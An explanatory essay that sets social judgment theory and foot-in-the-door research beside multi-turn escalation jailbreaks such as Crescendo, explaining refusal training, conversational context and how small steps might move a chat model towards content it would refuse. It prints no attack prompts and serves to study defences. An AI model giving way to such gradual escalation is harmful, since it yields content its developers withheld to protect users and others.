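# Latitudes of Acceptance and Incremental Escalation Attacks on Aligned Models

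## What is a latitude of acceptance, and what is an escalation attack?

Social judgment theory, from social psychology, describes how people weigh a persuasive message against the view they already hold. Muzafer Sherif developed it around 1960 with Carl Hovland and Carolyn Sherif. It holds that people accept views close to their own and reject distant ones. This suggests that a persuader who wants a large change may do better to seek it in small steps. An escalation attack is a way of getting an AI chat model to produce text that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker opens with harmless requests and moves in small steps towards one the model would refuse if asked outright.

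Several researchers have described attacks on models in terms taken from the psychology of persuasion, and the similarity is easy to see. If models give way for reasons similar to people's, decades of research on how people yield to persuasion, and how to help them resist it, would be relevant to AI safety. Otherwise, the borrowed terms could lead developers to adopt ineffective defences.

### Positions and latitudes

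Suppose a town is arguing about cars in its centre, and the possible views run from 1 (cars may go anywhere, free of charge) to 9 (no private cars at all). One resident favours 3, a small charge at rush hour. This is her own position, also called her anchor. (Numerical anchoring is a different effect, in which a number someone has already considered pulls a later estimate towards it.) She could live with 2 or 4, so her latitude of acceptance runs from 2 to 4. She finds 7, 8 and 9 objectionable, and these make up her latitude of rejection. She has no firm opinion on 1, 5 and 6, which make up her latitude of noncommitment.

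According to the theory, people also misjudge where other views lie. A councillor who argues for 4 may sound to her as if he were arguing for 3, an error called assimilation. One who argues for 7 may sound as if he wants to ban cars altogether, an error called contrast. As O'Keefe explains in the encyclopedia entry *Social Judgment Theory*, both errors protect her existing view, since the first message seems to require no change and the second seems to require far too much. Her view is most likely to change when the discrepancy, the distance between the message and her own position, is small to moderate. Even then, O'Keefe expects only a small change.

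So nobody will talk her from 3 to 8 in one speech. A patient campaigner might argue for 5, wait until she has moved, and then argue for 6. But this plan assumes that her latitudes move with her position, which an experiment with a single message cannot test.

The width of the latitudes depends on ego-involvement, meaning how central the issue is to a person's sense of self. A shopkeeper whose customers all arrive by car might also favour 3 but reject everything from 5 upwards. According to the theory, high involvement widens the latitude of rejection, mostly by shrinking the latitude of noncommitment. The theory describes an attitude by three ranges instead of a single score because a poll that asked only for people's preferred policy would not distinguish the resident from the shopkeeper.

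Psychologists find the ranges by having people sort statements. *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* (Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, 1973) describes two procedures. In one, the own-categories method, a person sorts a stack of statements into as many piles as seem necessary, from least to most favourable. The researcher asks only afterwards which piles are acceptable and which are objectionable, and counts statements in unlabelled piles as noncommitment. Gian Sarup, a member of the team, gave 50 statements about India to Indian students abroad, telling them he needed help with a questionnaire. Ten committed nationalists rejected about 30 of the statements on average. Ten students who also thought well of India but took no part in its affairs rejected about 15.

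Sarup then found nearly the same gap, 31 against 16, among 67 students at one university. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had divided these students into more and less involved by whether they rejected more than half of the statements. That division did not determine the number of piles they used. The more involved students drew coarser distinctions, using about three piles, while the others used between four and five.

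The method of ordered alternatives is quicker. It uses nine statements ranked from one extreme to the other, like the nine views on cars. The person goes through the list four times, picking the most acceptable statement, then any others that are acceptable, then the most objectionable, then any others that are objectionable. H. Lewis Rodgers used this method with left-wing and conservative student groups in the United States. The students also marked their own position and those of ten politicians on a nine-centimetre line. Most members of both groups took the same side on one issue, the flow of gold out of the country. The conservatives still placed politicians they did not find credible 4.8 centimetres from themselves, while the left-wing students placed those they did not find credible only 2.3 centimetres away.

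Sherif and colleagues interpreted this as contrast, strengthened by involvement, since the conservatives discussed gold at their meetings and the left-wing group did not. But by the researchers' other measure of involvement, the size of the latitude of rejection, the left-wing students would be the more involved group, because they rejected more of the nine statements on gold than the conservatives did (4.2 against 3.7). The latitudes are simple to measure, but this case shows that their width can be a misleading gauge of how much someone cares.

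### How a chat model refuses, and what it reads

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, choosing each according to what the preceding text makes probable. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing and then, in a stage called post-training, teach it to act as an assistant. Refusal comes from this later stage. In the simplest method the developer mixes ordinary requests and good answers with harmful requests and refusals, and adjusts the model until it imitates the sample answers. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals need make up only about 5% of the examples to bring safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. Formally, the training minimises the average of

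−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the pieces of the sample answer, and π is the probability that the model gives to each piece after everything before it. The model therefore acquires no standing rule against a subject. It acquires a high probability of refusing, given x, and a different x can bring a different probability.

Developers have since moved beyond this recipe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt looked. With GPT-5, OpenAI began to judge the model's answer instead. Training penalizes answers that violate the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewards helpfulness within the policy. A model trained this way may answer a questionable request in general terms and withhold the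 details, so there is no sharp boundary between the requests it grants and those it refuses.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three fairly small open models to refuse, using three different training methods, and found that the method, not just the training data, changed how the model computes a refusal. No method achieved all three of their goals, which were refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. The phrase "refusal tendency" may therefore refer to different mechanisms in different models.

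In a conversation, the context takes the place of x. The context is all the text the model reads when it writes its next reply. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. At the fifth turn, the model reads the first four turns, including its own replies, and then the fifth message. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes this cycle, in which each reply becomes part of the next input. The model keeps no separate private record. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the interface for developers stores nothing between requests, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again each time. The program may include earlier "replies" that the model never wrote. Very long conversations are a partial exception, because some services drop or summarise the oldest part.

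The model is unchanged when the conversation ends. If the resident moves to 5 on Monday, she may well still be at 5 on Tuesday, but a model that granted an unusual request on Monday starts Tuesday's conversation with its original tendency to refuse. Chat services can add a memory that brings information from old conversations into new ones. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes one that is on by default for individual plans and not used in incognito chats, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT users review or delete what its memory holds. These features do not retrain the model, so they can affect a later refusal only through the context.

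### Jailbreaks and gradual escalation

Microsoft (2024) defines an AI jailbreak as a technique that can cause a system's guardrails to fail, meaning its refusal training and any filters around the model. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2025) describes a jailbreak as an attempt to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Many jailbreaks fit in a single message, but an escalation attack spreads over several turns, and none of its messages needs to look alarming.

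Crescendo is the best-known escalation attack. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft made it public in April 2024 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Microsoft reported in its announcement that the attack usually needed fewer than ten turns, and that the company's ordinary prompt filters missed it at first because each message was harmless on its own.

The attack depends on conversation history. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of ways to test models, notes that a model is harder to attack this way if it keeps little or no history. This doesn't help developers much, since few people want an assistant that forgets the previous message.

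Some developers now test for gradual attacks separately. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. Scores on direct requests evidently don't predict behaviour over a whole conversation well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely in severe cases where the danger is clear only from the broader context.

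Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge, often another language model, rules that the model produced the forbidden content. In *PsychoPass* (2026), a judge model scores every reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets the attacker's goal, and an attempt succeeds if any score crosses 0.8 within eight turns. A lower threshold would raise the success rate even if the model's replies stayed the same, so rates from studies with different judges and thresholds are hard to compare. An attacker with eight turns also has eight chances to cross the threshold, while a single direct request has one, so a fair test of whether gradual escalation helps has to account for the extra chances.

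### What "mirror" can mean

Researchers have compared escalation attacks to human persuasion since the attacks were first described. In the 2024 version of *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich and colleagues wrote that their strategy, Crescendo, "mirrors" foot-in-the-door, the tactic of getting agreement to a small request first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. Some weeks earlier, *Foot In The Door* (2024) had explained jailbreaks through cognitive consistency, people's tendency to keep new actions in line with earlier ones. Microsoft's announcement counted Crescendo among "social engineering attacks". Wang and Koch (2026) then applied the latitude of acceptance itself to language models in *Beyond Sycophancy*.

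Set side by side, the proposed analogy looks like this.

| In a person | In a model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Own position on an issue | Refusal tendency before the conversation starts | A position is a point on a scale; a refusal tendency is a set of probabilities across many requests |
| Latitude of acceptance | Range of requests the model grants | The person agrees with an opinion; the model carries out a task |
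| Message a little way from the person's own position | Request a little way beyond the last reply | The theory measures distance from the receiver's own view; the attacker builds on what the model has just written |

The word "mirror" can carry three claims of very different strength, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

The analogy between people and models may mean only that a series of small steps gets from both what a direct request does not. A researcher can test this by giving the gradual and direct approaches the same number of tries and comparing how often each succeeds. The result does not show how either people or models work internally.

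It may also mean that people and models respond in the same way to distance and order. Besides an advantage for small steps, social judgment theory predicts that acceptance should fall as a message gets further from the recipient's own position, and should drop sharply once the message enters the latitude of rejection. If the latitudes shift along with that position, the same messages should also work better in rising order than in a shuffled one. Wang and Koch tested the effect of distance by taking a model's first answer to a moral dilemma, on a scale from 1 to 7, as its own position, and then presenting arguments for answers between one and six points away. This closely resembles Sherif's procedure, but the models were giving opinions and had nothing to refuse, so the results may not hold for forbidden requests.

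Incremental requests may work on people and models for the same reason or for different ones. A person who has granted a small favour may agree to a larger one because she has begun to see herself as someone who helps, or because she dislikes looking inconsistent. A model may simply be continuing the pattern in its context, where its earlier compliant replies make another one more probable. These processes could produce identical success rates, and even identical curves. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change what the model reads, for example by removing its earlier replies, while keeping the final request the same.

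The difference matters when choosing a defence. Judging each request as if it were the first could help both people and models, even if they have only the outcome in common. Inoculation exposes people to a weakened persuasive attack and its refutation so that they resist the full attack later. It assumes that they remember the first encounter and want to protect a view. A model has no such memory unless a developer puts the lesson into its training or context.

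## What does social judgment theory predict, and how well has it held up?

Social judgment theory's main prediction is that attitude change depends on discrepancy, the distance between a message's position and the receiver's own. Within the latitude of acceptance, greater discrepancy produces more change. The amount of change levels off somewhere in the latitude of noncommitment and shrinks in the latitude of rejection. At the far end, the receiver may move away from the message, which psychologists call a boomerang or backfire effect. Nash (1976), in *The Effectiveness of Interposing Time Intervals Between Message Segments*, drew this as a curve that rises, turns down and falls below zero. He cautioned that the data supported the curve's general shape but did not establish where it turns, which probably varies with the speaker's credibility and the receiver's personality.

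Small steps are worthwhile because the curve bends. If attitude change kept rising with the distance between the request and the person's current position, a persuader would do best to ask for everything at once.

### The prediction as a rule

Physicists who simulate public opinion have turned the curve into a rule that is simple enough to calculate with. In the version by Chau, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution*, two people meet and both may change their minds. For a single receiver at position x who hears a message at position m, the rule becomes:

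- if |m − x| ≤ a, the receiver moves part of the way to the message, and x becomes x + μ(m − x);
- if a < |m − x| < r, the receiver stays put;
- if |m − x| ≥ r, the receiver moves away, and x becomes x − λ(m − x).

Here a is the distance at which the latitude of acceptance ends, and r is where the latitude of rejection begins. The fractions μ and λ set how far the receiver moves toward the message or away from it, respectively. Chau and colleagues mostly used 0.20 for μ and 0.05 for λ, because experiments had found that people retreat from a message less than they approach one. A receiver already at the end of the scale cannot retreat any further.

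Take a scale from 0 to 10 and a receiver at 0, with a = 2, r = 5 and each message closing half the gap (μ = 0.5). A message at 10 is deep in her latitude of rejection and does not move her. If a persuader starts with a message at 2 instead, she moves to 1. A message at 3 then moves her to 2. Each further message, placed two points ahead of her, moves her one more point, so after eight messages she is at 8 and a message at 10 is just acceptable. In general, one message can move her at most μa, so it takes (T − a)/(μa) messages to make a target T acceptable.

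This calculation assumes that her latitudes move with her, because the rule measures every distance from her current position. If they instead stay fixed around her starting point, the message at 2 still moves her to 1, but the messages at 3 and 4 fall in her latitude of noncommitment and have no effect, and everything at 5 or above falls in her latitude of rejection. The persuader can then do no better than repeat the message at 2, which moves her to 1.5, then 1.75, and never past 2.

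Her latitudes might also move more slowly than she does. Suppose the upper edge of her latitude of acceptance moves k points for every point she moves, so that it lies at 2 + kx when she is at x. If each message sits exactly on that edge, she approaches x = 2/(1 − k), where her position would meet the edge, and goes no further. With k = 0.5 she never gets past 4. For 10 to become acceptable, k must be greater than 0.8. Gradual persuasion over a long distance therefore needs a latitude that moves almost as far as the receiver does.

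Writers on the theory also disagree about the best step size. According to Chau and colleagues, the persuader should aim near the border between the latitudes of acceptance and noncommitment, because messages in the middle of the latitude of noncommitment have little effect. Nash relied on a 1969 summary by Kiesler, Collins and Miller, who put the best target further out, near the start of the latitude of rejection. If they are right, the persuader in the example could take steps of just under 5, and three messages would bring the receiver past 7. But steps of that size would have little effect if Chau and colleagues are right.

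Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, proposed a smoother model, in which an opinion is a set of probabilities, one for each possible position. The receiver first averages her probabilities with the speaker's and then pulls the result back towards her original view:

new pₖ ∝ √( pₖ [ε pₖ + (1 − ε) qₖ] )

Here pₖ is the probability she gives to position k, qₖ is the speaker's, and ε is the weight she puts on her own opinion. She doesn't change her mind if the speaker's opinion is identical to hers or if the two don't overlap. In this model, a patient persuader can make a position she considers very unlikely more likely over several messages, but a position to which she gives a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

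### Lifted weights and prohibition

The theory's account of judgement grew out of experiments in which people lifted weights. *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (Muzafer Sherif, Taub and Hovland, 1958) reported on six male students at the University of Oklahoma. They pulled a handle to lift hidden weights of 55 to 141 grams and rated each from 1 to 6. In later sessions, before each judgement, the students lifted a reference weight that the experimenter told them to call a 6. Each of these sessions used one of nine reference weights, from 141 to 347 grams. Each student made 3,000 judgements in all.

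When the reference weight was 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the series, the students' ratings shifted upwards, towards it, an effect called assimilation. Heavier reference weights produced contrast, in which the ratings shifted downwards and clustered at the low end of the scale. All six students showed this pattern with only minor variation. Two smaller experiments, with four students and three, used reference weights at and below the bottom of the series and produced the same two effects in the opposite directions. The range that produced assimilation was rather narrow, although the researchers expected it to widen with a wider series of weights.

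The data are orderly, but part of the contrast may come from the instructions. A student who has to call 347 grams a 6 can hardly keep calling 141 grams a 6, so he may change his rating of the lighter weight even though it feels the same. The experiment also involved no persuasion. Its link to attitudes is the idea that people judge things by their own standards. In Nash's example, a watchmaker tends to judge the same objects to be heavier than a weightlifter does, and a person's own opinion is supposed to serve as a similar standard for judging the opinions of others.

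Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif had already tested the idea on a live political issue, in a study published in 1957. The issue was prohibition in Oklahoma, then the only American state with a complete ban on making and selling spirits. Five attempts at repeal had failed since 1907, according to Jackman and Sherif in *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue*. The researchers recruited people strongly in favour of the ban, the "drys", from the Women's Christian Temperance Union, the Salvation Army and strict denominational colleges. The "wets" were personal acquaintances of the experimenters, and the moderates were other college students. According to Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, people changed their opinions most when the message was a moderate distance from their own view, and very little when it was close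 by or far away.

The theory predicts this bend, but the comparison has a weakness because researchers can't randomly assign people to the Temperance Union. Nash points out that the groups may have differed in age, education, intelligence or dogmatism, and any of these could affect how easily people change their minds.

Evidence that people misjudge a message also doesn't show that the misjudgement makes them resist it. A supporter of prohibition who hears a moderate speech as extreme might have kept her opinion even if she had heard it correctly. Kiesler, Collins and Miller concluded in 1969 that the data on attitude change largely fitted the theory's predictions, but that no data showed unequivocally that distorted judgement was the cause.

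### Credible speakers and straight lines

In other experiments, opinion change did not fall as the distance between the two views grew. Philip Zimbardo (1960) led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, and the further away the friend's supposed opinion was, the more they changed their own. Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) suspected that the speaker's credibility explained the conflicting results. A listener who faces an uncomfortable message can change her mind or think less of the speaker, and a highly credible speaker is hard to dismiss. They separately varied the speaker's credibility and the message's distance from the listener's opinion. With a moderately credible speaker, opinion change rose and then fell as the message became more distant. With a highly credible speaker, it rose at first and did not fall significantly.

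Bochner and Insko (1966) thought that the earlier messages had not been extreme enough. They presented recommendations ranging from eight hours of sleep a night to none, and expected even a highly credible source to lose its effect eventually. For that source, the relationship between how extreme the recommendation was and how much opinions changed was significantly linear and not significantly curved. Opinion change dropped sharply at the most extreme recommendation, but the drop does not appear to have been statistically significant. Nash described the result as a curve with a later turning point for the more credible source. Nemecek described the curve as a prediction that the data did not clearly support, which seems the safer reading. Even a significant drop at that point would be weak evidence for a latitude of rejection, because advice to give up sleep is absurd as well as far from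 what people already believe.

These experiments also showed that listeners can doubt either the speaker or the message. Bochner and Insko measured opinions of each separately and found that people criticised the more credible speaker less but his message more. Aronson and colleagues had not found the expected rise in criticism of the speaker as discrepancy grew, and Nash suggests that they may have missed criticism of the message.

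The most awkward result for gradual persuasion comes from Cohen (1971). *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm* expressed several theories of attitude change as equations and compared them with the same data. Participants got to know five fictional characters through written sketches and short videotaped self-portraits. Each character then described each of the other four, for twenty messages in total. Participants' attitudes towards the character described moved a constant fraction of the distance to the view expressed in the message, regardless of what they thought of the speaker.

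If people always behaved like this, small steps would be less effective than blunt demands. In the worked example, three messages at 10 would move a receiver who closed half of every gap from 0 to 5, then to 7.5 and then to 8.75, further than eight small steps would. Cohen noted, though, that social judgment theory could also explain the result if the participants had little ego-involvement, and people are unlikely to be deeply involved in their opinion of a made-up character.

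Muzafer Sherif defended the theory as a whole in a similar way in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology* (1970). He acknowledged that some experiments had found more change with more distant messages, while others had found the most change at moderate distance. He argued that these contradictions form a pattern once one considers how involving the topic was, who was speaking, and how many clear options people had for their answers. This is plausible, and the experiments on credibility support part of it. But if researchers identify the relevant circumstances only after seeing the results, they can reconcile almost any curve with the theory.

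Nemecek tested a different objection, raised by the sociologist Stan Kaplowitz and the communication researcher Edward Fink. They had suggested that discrepancy, the difference between the message and the listener's own position, might have no effect, and that what matters is surprise, the difference between the message and the position the listener expected the speaker to take. Making a message more extreme, as Bochner and Insko had done, changes both at once. Nemecek studied 183 students at a small liberal arts college and chose the topic from two rules they lived under, compulsory chapel and restricted visiting hours in the dormitories. He varied the speaker as well as the message, so he could change discrepancy while keeping surprise nearly constant. Discrepancy still had an effect of its own, contrary to the hypothesis he had set out to test. It therefore does seem to matter, though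 the finding does not settle the shape of the curve.

### Misheard or discounted?

Fink and colleagues offered a different explanation of the bend in 1983. In their model a person's final position is a weighted average of her old opinion and the message, and she gives the message less weight the further away it feels. Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, give a later form of it:

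R = (w₀s₀ + wΔs) / (w₀ + wΔ), with Δ = e^(−γψ) and ψ = kD/P

R is the final position, s₀ is the old opinion, and s is the position of the message. The weights on s₀ and s are w₀ and w. D is the actual distance between the message and the old opinion, and ψ is how large that distance feels. P is the range of positions the receiver has in mind, and a wider range makes the same distance feel smaller. The constant k scales the felt distance, and γ sets how quickly the weight falls as ψ grows.

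Suppose again that the receiver is at 0 on a ten-point scale, that the two weights are equal, and that γψ is half the distance. A message at 2 then moves her by 0.54, a message at 5 by 0.38, and a message at 10 by 0.07. The curve rises and falls, as in social judgment theory, but it never drops below zero, because a message that she discounts almost completely barely moves her.

The 1983 data fitted this model significantly better than a straight line, but the evidence for a bend was much stronger among people who had a second message for comparison than among those who received only one. When γ is zero, the discounting disappears and the relationship is a straight line. Fink and colleagues estimated γ at 0.004 (standard error 0.003) for people who received one message, which is hard to distinguish from zero, and at 0.015 (standard error 0.004) for people who received two.

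Huang and colleagues then tested four models of felt distance, in which it reduces the weight of a message, shifts the position that people think the message takes, does both, or does neither. They made the range of positions of 448 people narrow, moderate or wide, then gave each person a message at one of three distances. The original model, in which distance reduces only the weight, got the most support.

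The 2021 result is more of a problem for the mechanism in social judgment theory than for the curve. Contrast implies that people reject a distant message partly because they hear it as more distant than it is. The result suggests that they may place the message about right and then give it little weight. A persuader would see little difference between the two. The difference matters more for a comparison with language models, because a model that gives little weight to a distant request need not have misread it.

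### How much involvement explains

If involvement widens the latitude of rejection, highly involved people should be harder to move. Carolyn Sherif and colleagues found in 1973 that more involved participants changed their attitudes less after short messages. It is hard to know whether involvement was responsible, because in the earlier studies all the highly involved groups also held extreme views. Some evidence suggests that resistance also depends partly on personality. Nash cites Miller and Devine (1968), who measured people's latitudes of rejection on about 30 attitudes and found that people with typically broad latitudes were harder to persuade. He also cites Powell (1966), who found that more dogmatic people had broader latitudes of rejection and more extreme positions.

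Beck and Nebergall separated involvement from extremity during the 1966 Senate campaign in Texas. Many Democrats there were undecided or gave lukewarm support to one of the candidates. Some of them withdrew from politics while others stayed active. The active ones had latitudes of rejection nearly as large as those of people with extreme positions, while the inactive ones rejected few positions and were noncommittal about many. Someone without an extreme position can evidently still find many positions objectionable. But these voters chose whether to be active, so the study does not show that involvement caused the difference.

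Experimenters have also tried to create involvement, with mixed results. In Zimbardo's experiment with the disagreeing friends, some students heard that their answers would be a good indication of their values and personality. These students changed their opinions more. As Zimbardo pointed out, they were probably concerned about making a good impression rather than about the issue. In three other studies from the mid-1960s, experimenters led people to feel that their initial position was important, and those people did become more resistant.

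Even here it is hard to say what would have counted against the theory. Muzafer Sherif and Hovland had suggested in 1961 that a little involvement makes people more interested and easier to persuade, and that only strong involvement produces resistance. Unless researchers can measure where participants start in that range, they cannot predict whether a modest increase in involvement should raise or lower persuasion.

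Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly cleared up much of this confusion in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, a 1989 meta-analysis, by separating studies in which an issue touched people's lasting values from studies in which it affected a practical outcome for them. People whose values were at stake were harder to persuade, as social judgment theory predicts. People with a practical stake were more persuaded by strong arguments and less persuaded by weak ones. The prediction about involvement therefore holds up reasonably well for the deeply held commitments that interested the Sherifs, but poorly as a general law.

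### Do people move away?

Nash wrote in 1976 that the boomerang effect seemed well supported, though he thought it required an extreme message, a weak source and a strongly involved receiver. By 2014 Chau and colleagues were calling it perhaps the most controversial part of the theory and noted that some social psychologists doubted its existence. Others did not consider it part of the theory's core. Cohen had already written several versions of Sherif's model, including one where the shift away from the message grows with the message's distance from the receiver's position, one where the shift levels off, and one where it doesn't occur.

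The largest tests of a related effect have found evidence against it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter showed more than 10,000 people corrections of false or misleading political claims on 52 issues, many of them chosen because they divided the parties. They found no correction that made people believe the claim more firmly. This suggests that the boomerang effect is rare, but does not rule it out among people as committed as the Oklahoma drys, because correcting a fact is not the same as arguing for a policy.

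The argument for small steps depends on persuasion falling at large distances, not on the boomerang effect. If λ is zero in the worked example, a message at 10 still has no effect, and the eight small steps still work. The fall in persuasion has better support than the boomerang effect, though mainly for speakers of moderate credibility.

No large preregistered replication of the latitude predictions seems to exist, although it is hard to be certain. In preregistration, researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, so they can't adjust them afterwards. Researchers have tested cognitive dissonance theory, on which Aronson and colleagues drew, across many laboratories. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that attitudes changed whether or not participants had acted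 freely, which contradicted the main prediction of a standard experimental set-up. Willem Sleegers, one of the lead authors, remarked that many established findings on dissonance come from decades-old papers that did not follow current best practice. The classic work on latitudes is just as old, and its best-known laboratory demonstration relies on data from six students.

### Small steps put to the test

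All of this evidence concerns the effect of a single message on an opinion. Nash tried to test the gradual strategy. He took university students who had been favourable to smoking marijuana and gave them a message against it in four parts, each taking a stronger position than the one before. One group read all four parts in a single sitting, and the other read one part a week. He expected the weekly group to change more, because each part would have time to shift their opinion, widen their latitude of acceptance and make the next part seem less extreme. He found no guidance in the literature on how long this should take.

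In a pilot study he compared gaps of no time, one week and two weeks. All three groups moved significantly towards the message. The one-week group moved furthest, but the differences between the groups were too small to be reliable. The position that students found most objectionable also shifted, significantly in two of the groups, in the opposite direction to the one they found most acceptable. This is some evidence that people's latitudes move. However, every group received the message, so the study could not measure how much opinions would have drifted without it. The Connecticut legislature was debating legalisation at the time, which could also have changed opinions.

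The main study's results were mixed. Nash counted students as highly involved if they rejected at least four of the positions on his scale, which left 34 in the single-sitting group and 26 in the weekly group. The table shows how the position these students found most acceptable changed.

| | All four parts at once | One part a week |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the message | 41% | 50% |
| Did not move | 53% | 31% |
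| Moved away from the message | 6% | 19% |

Weekly delivery produced more movement in both directions. The share of students who moved closer minus the share who moved away was 35% for the single sitting and 31% for the weekly parts, slightly against the prediction. The weekly group also ended up rating marijuana as less dangerous than the single-sitting group did. The results did support weekly delivery on the measure Nash had chosen as his main test, the students' estimates of how much they would smoke over the next four weeks. The argument for weekly delivery depends on the latitudes of acceptance and rejection widening and narrowing along the way, but their width did not change significantly in either group.

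These numbers concern the spacing of messages, not the size of the steps between them, because both groups read the same graded series and nobody received only the most extreme part. If opinions can shift within minutes, the students who read everything in one sitting were also approached gradually. That possibility matters for the comparison with escalation attacks, which usually take place within a single conversation.

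Nash also saw how a series of messages might go wrong. If the first message makes a listener think a little less of the speaker, the listener will receive the second less favorably, and because the second is also more extreme, it may reduce the speaker's credibility further. In the earlier rule, a would shrink with every step. He suggested starting with very moderate messages and perhaps using a different speaker for each part of the series.

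In a 1983 experiment by Fink and colleagues, people who received an extreme message and then a moderate one changed their beliefs more than people who received the same messages in the reverse order. This is some evidence against gradual persuasion. The researchers proposed that the extreme message makes the moderate one feel closer. In the weighted-average example, doubling the range of positions that the receiver has in mind raises the effect of a message at 5 from 0.38 to 1.11. The experiment is a limited test of gradual persuasion, because it used only two messages and the "moderate" one already lay outside the latitude of acceptance, which makes it a large first step. Still, if order matters because it changes what people compare a message with, a persuader may sometimes gain more by opening with a demand that is certain to be rejected.

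## Do small first steps lead people to larger ones?

The experiments on latitudes measured what people believe, but someone running an escalation attack doesn't need to change any beliefs. The closest human parallel is a person who complies with one request after another. Psychologists have studied such sequences since the 1960s, using requests for favours, orders to hurt someone and opportunities to cheat.

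### Soap and road signs

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect in 1966. They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them eight questions about the soap they used. A few days later they made a much larger request, asking whether five or six men could come into the woman's home for two hours to go through the cupboards and list her household products. Among the women who had answered the soap questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who heard only the large request.

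Two more groups help to explain the difference. In one, the women agreed to answer the questions but the caller never asked them, and 33.3% later accepted the visit. In the other, the caller only described his organisation, and 27.8% accepted. Having spoken to the caller before therefore explains little of the gap. But with only 36 women in each group, the difference between answering the questions and merely agreeing to answer them could be due to chance.

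In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser went door to door asking people to display a small sign or sign a petition, either about safe driving or about keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked the same people whether they would have a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn.

| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
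| Small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |

The last row matters more than the well-known 76% for a comparison with social judgment theory. A petition about the state's beauty differs from a billboard about driving in subject, task and who is asking, so signing one is not a small step towards accepting the other. If people gave way only because each request lay just beyond the last, those asked to sign the petition first should have agreed to the billboard about as often as people who had heard no earlier request, but nearly three times as many did. A closely related first request increased agreement further, but about half of the effect appeared without one.

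Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that Freedman and Fraser counted everyone who had heard the small request, even people who had refused it. This is the fairer method, because leaving out the refusers would have meant comparing unusually obliging people with everybody else. The percentages therefore show the effect of hearing a small request rather than granting one.

### A smaller effect than the first one

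Later experiments rarely found effects nearly this large. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found an average foot-in-the-door effect of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, expressed as a correlation. When about half of the people in a study agree to the larger request, a correlation of 0.1 means that those who heard a small request first agreed ten percentage points more often than those who did not. The correlation was 0.32 in the soap experiment and 0.59 in the most successful road-sign condition.

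Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. They reported in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. They also noted that no later study had found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

Compliance fell between the two dates, which may be part of the explanation. If hardly anyone will let strangers search their cupboards any more, a friendly phone call beforehand is unlikely to persuade many more people. But the original result may also have been partly luck, as large effects in small early studies often are.

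The effect also varies a good deal around the average. Jerry Burger's 1999 review found a larger effect when people carried out the first request instead of only agreeing to it, when the requester told them how helpful they were, and when the second request continued the first. Paying people for the first favour tends to weaken the effect.

Timing is the most important condition for a comparison with escalation attacks. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied who made the second request and how soon it came. The technique worked when a different person made the second request or when some time had passed. But when the same person asked for more straight away, people agreed less often than if they had heard no small request at all. Perhaps people who have just done a favour feel that they have done their share. An escalation attack normally matches this last case, with one requester and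 no pause.

### Why a small favour might matter

Freedman and Fraser suspected that the first favour changes how people see themselves. Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the following years, generalises this idea. It holds that people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as they would judge a stranger. A woman who answers a caller's questions about soap may conclude that she is cooperative, and then act that way. The theory explains the result of the petition about California's beauty well, because "I help with good causes" applies to road safety too.

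On the consistency account, a first step can lead to a larger one without changing a person's self-image. Isenberg and Brauer (2014), in *Commitment and Consistency*, explain that completing the first step, or preparatory act, creates a sense of commitment to the attitude behind it, and the wish to stay consistent with that attitude makes the larger request harder to refuse. The act can be almost anything relevant to the final request, such as signing a petition, completing a survey or reading an article, and some campaigns use several in a row. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) found some direct support for this account. Foot-in-the-door worked on people who said in a questionnaire that consistency mattered to them, but not on people who cared little about it.

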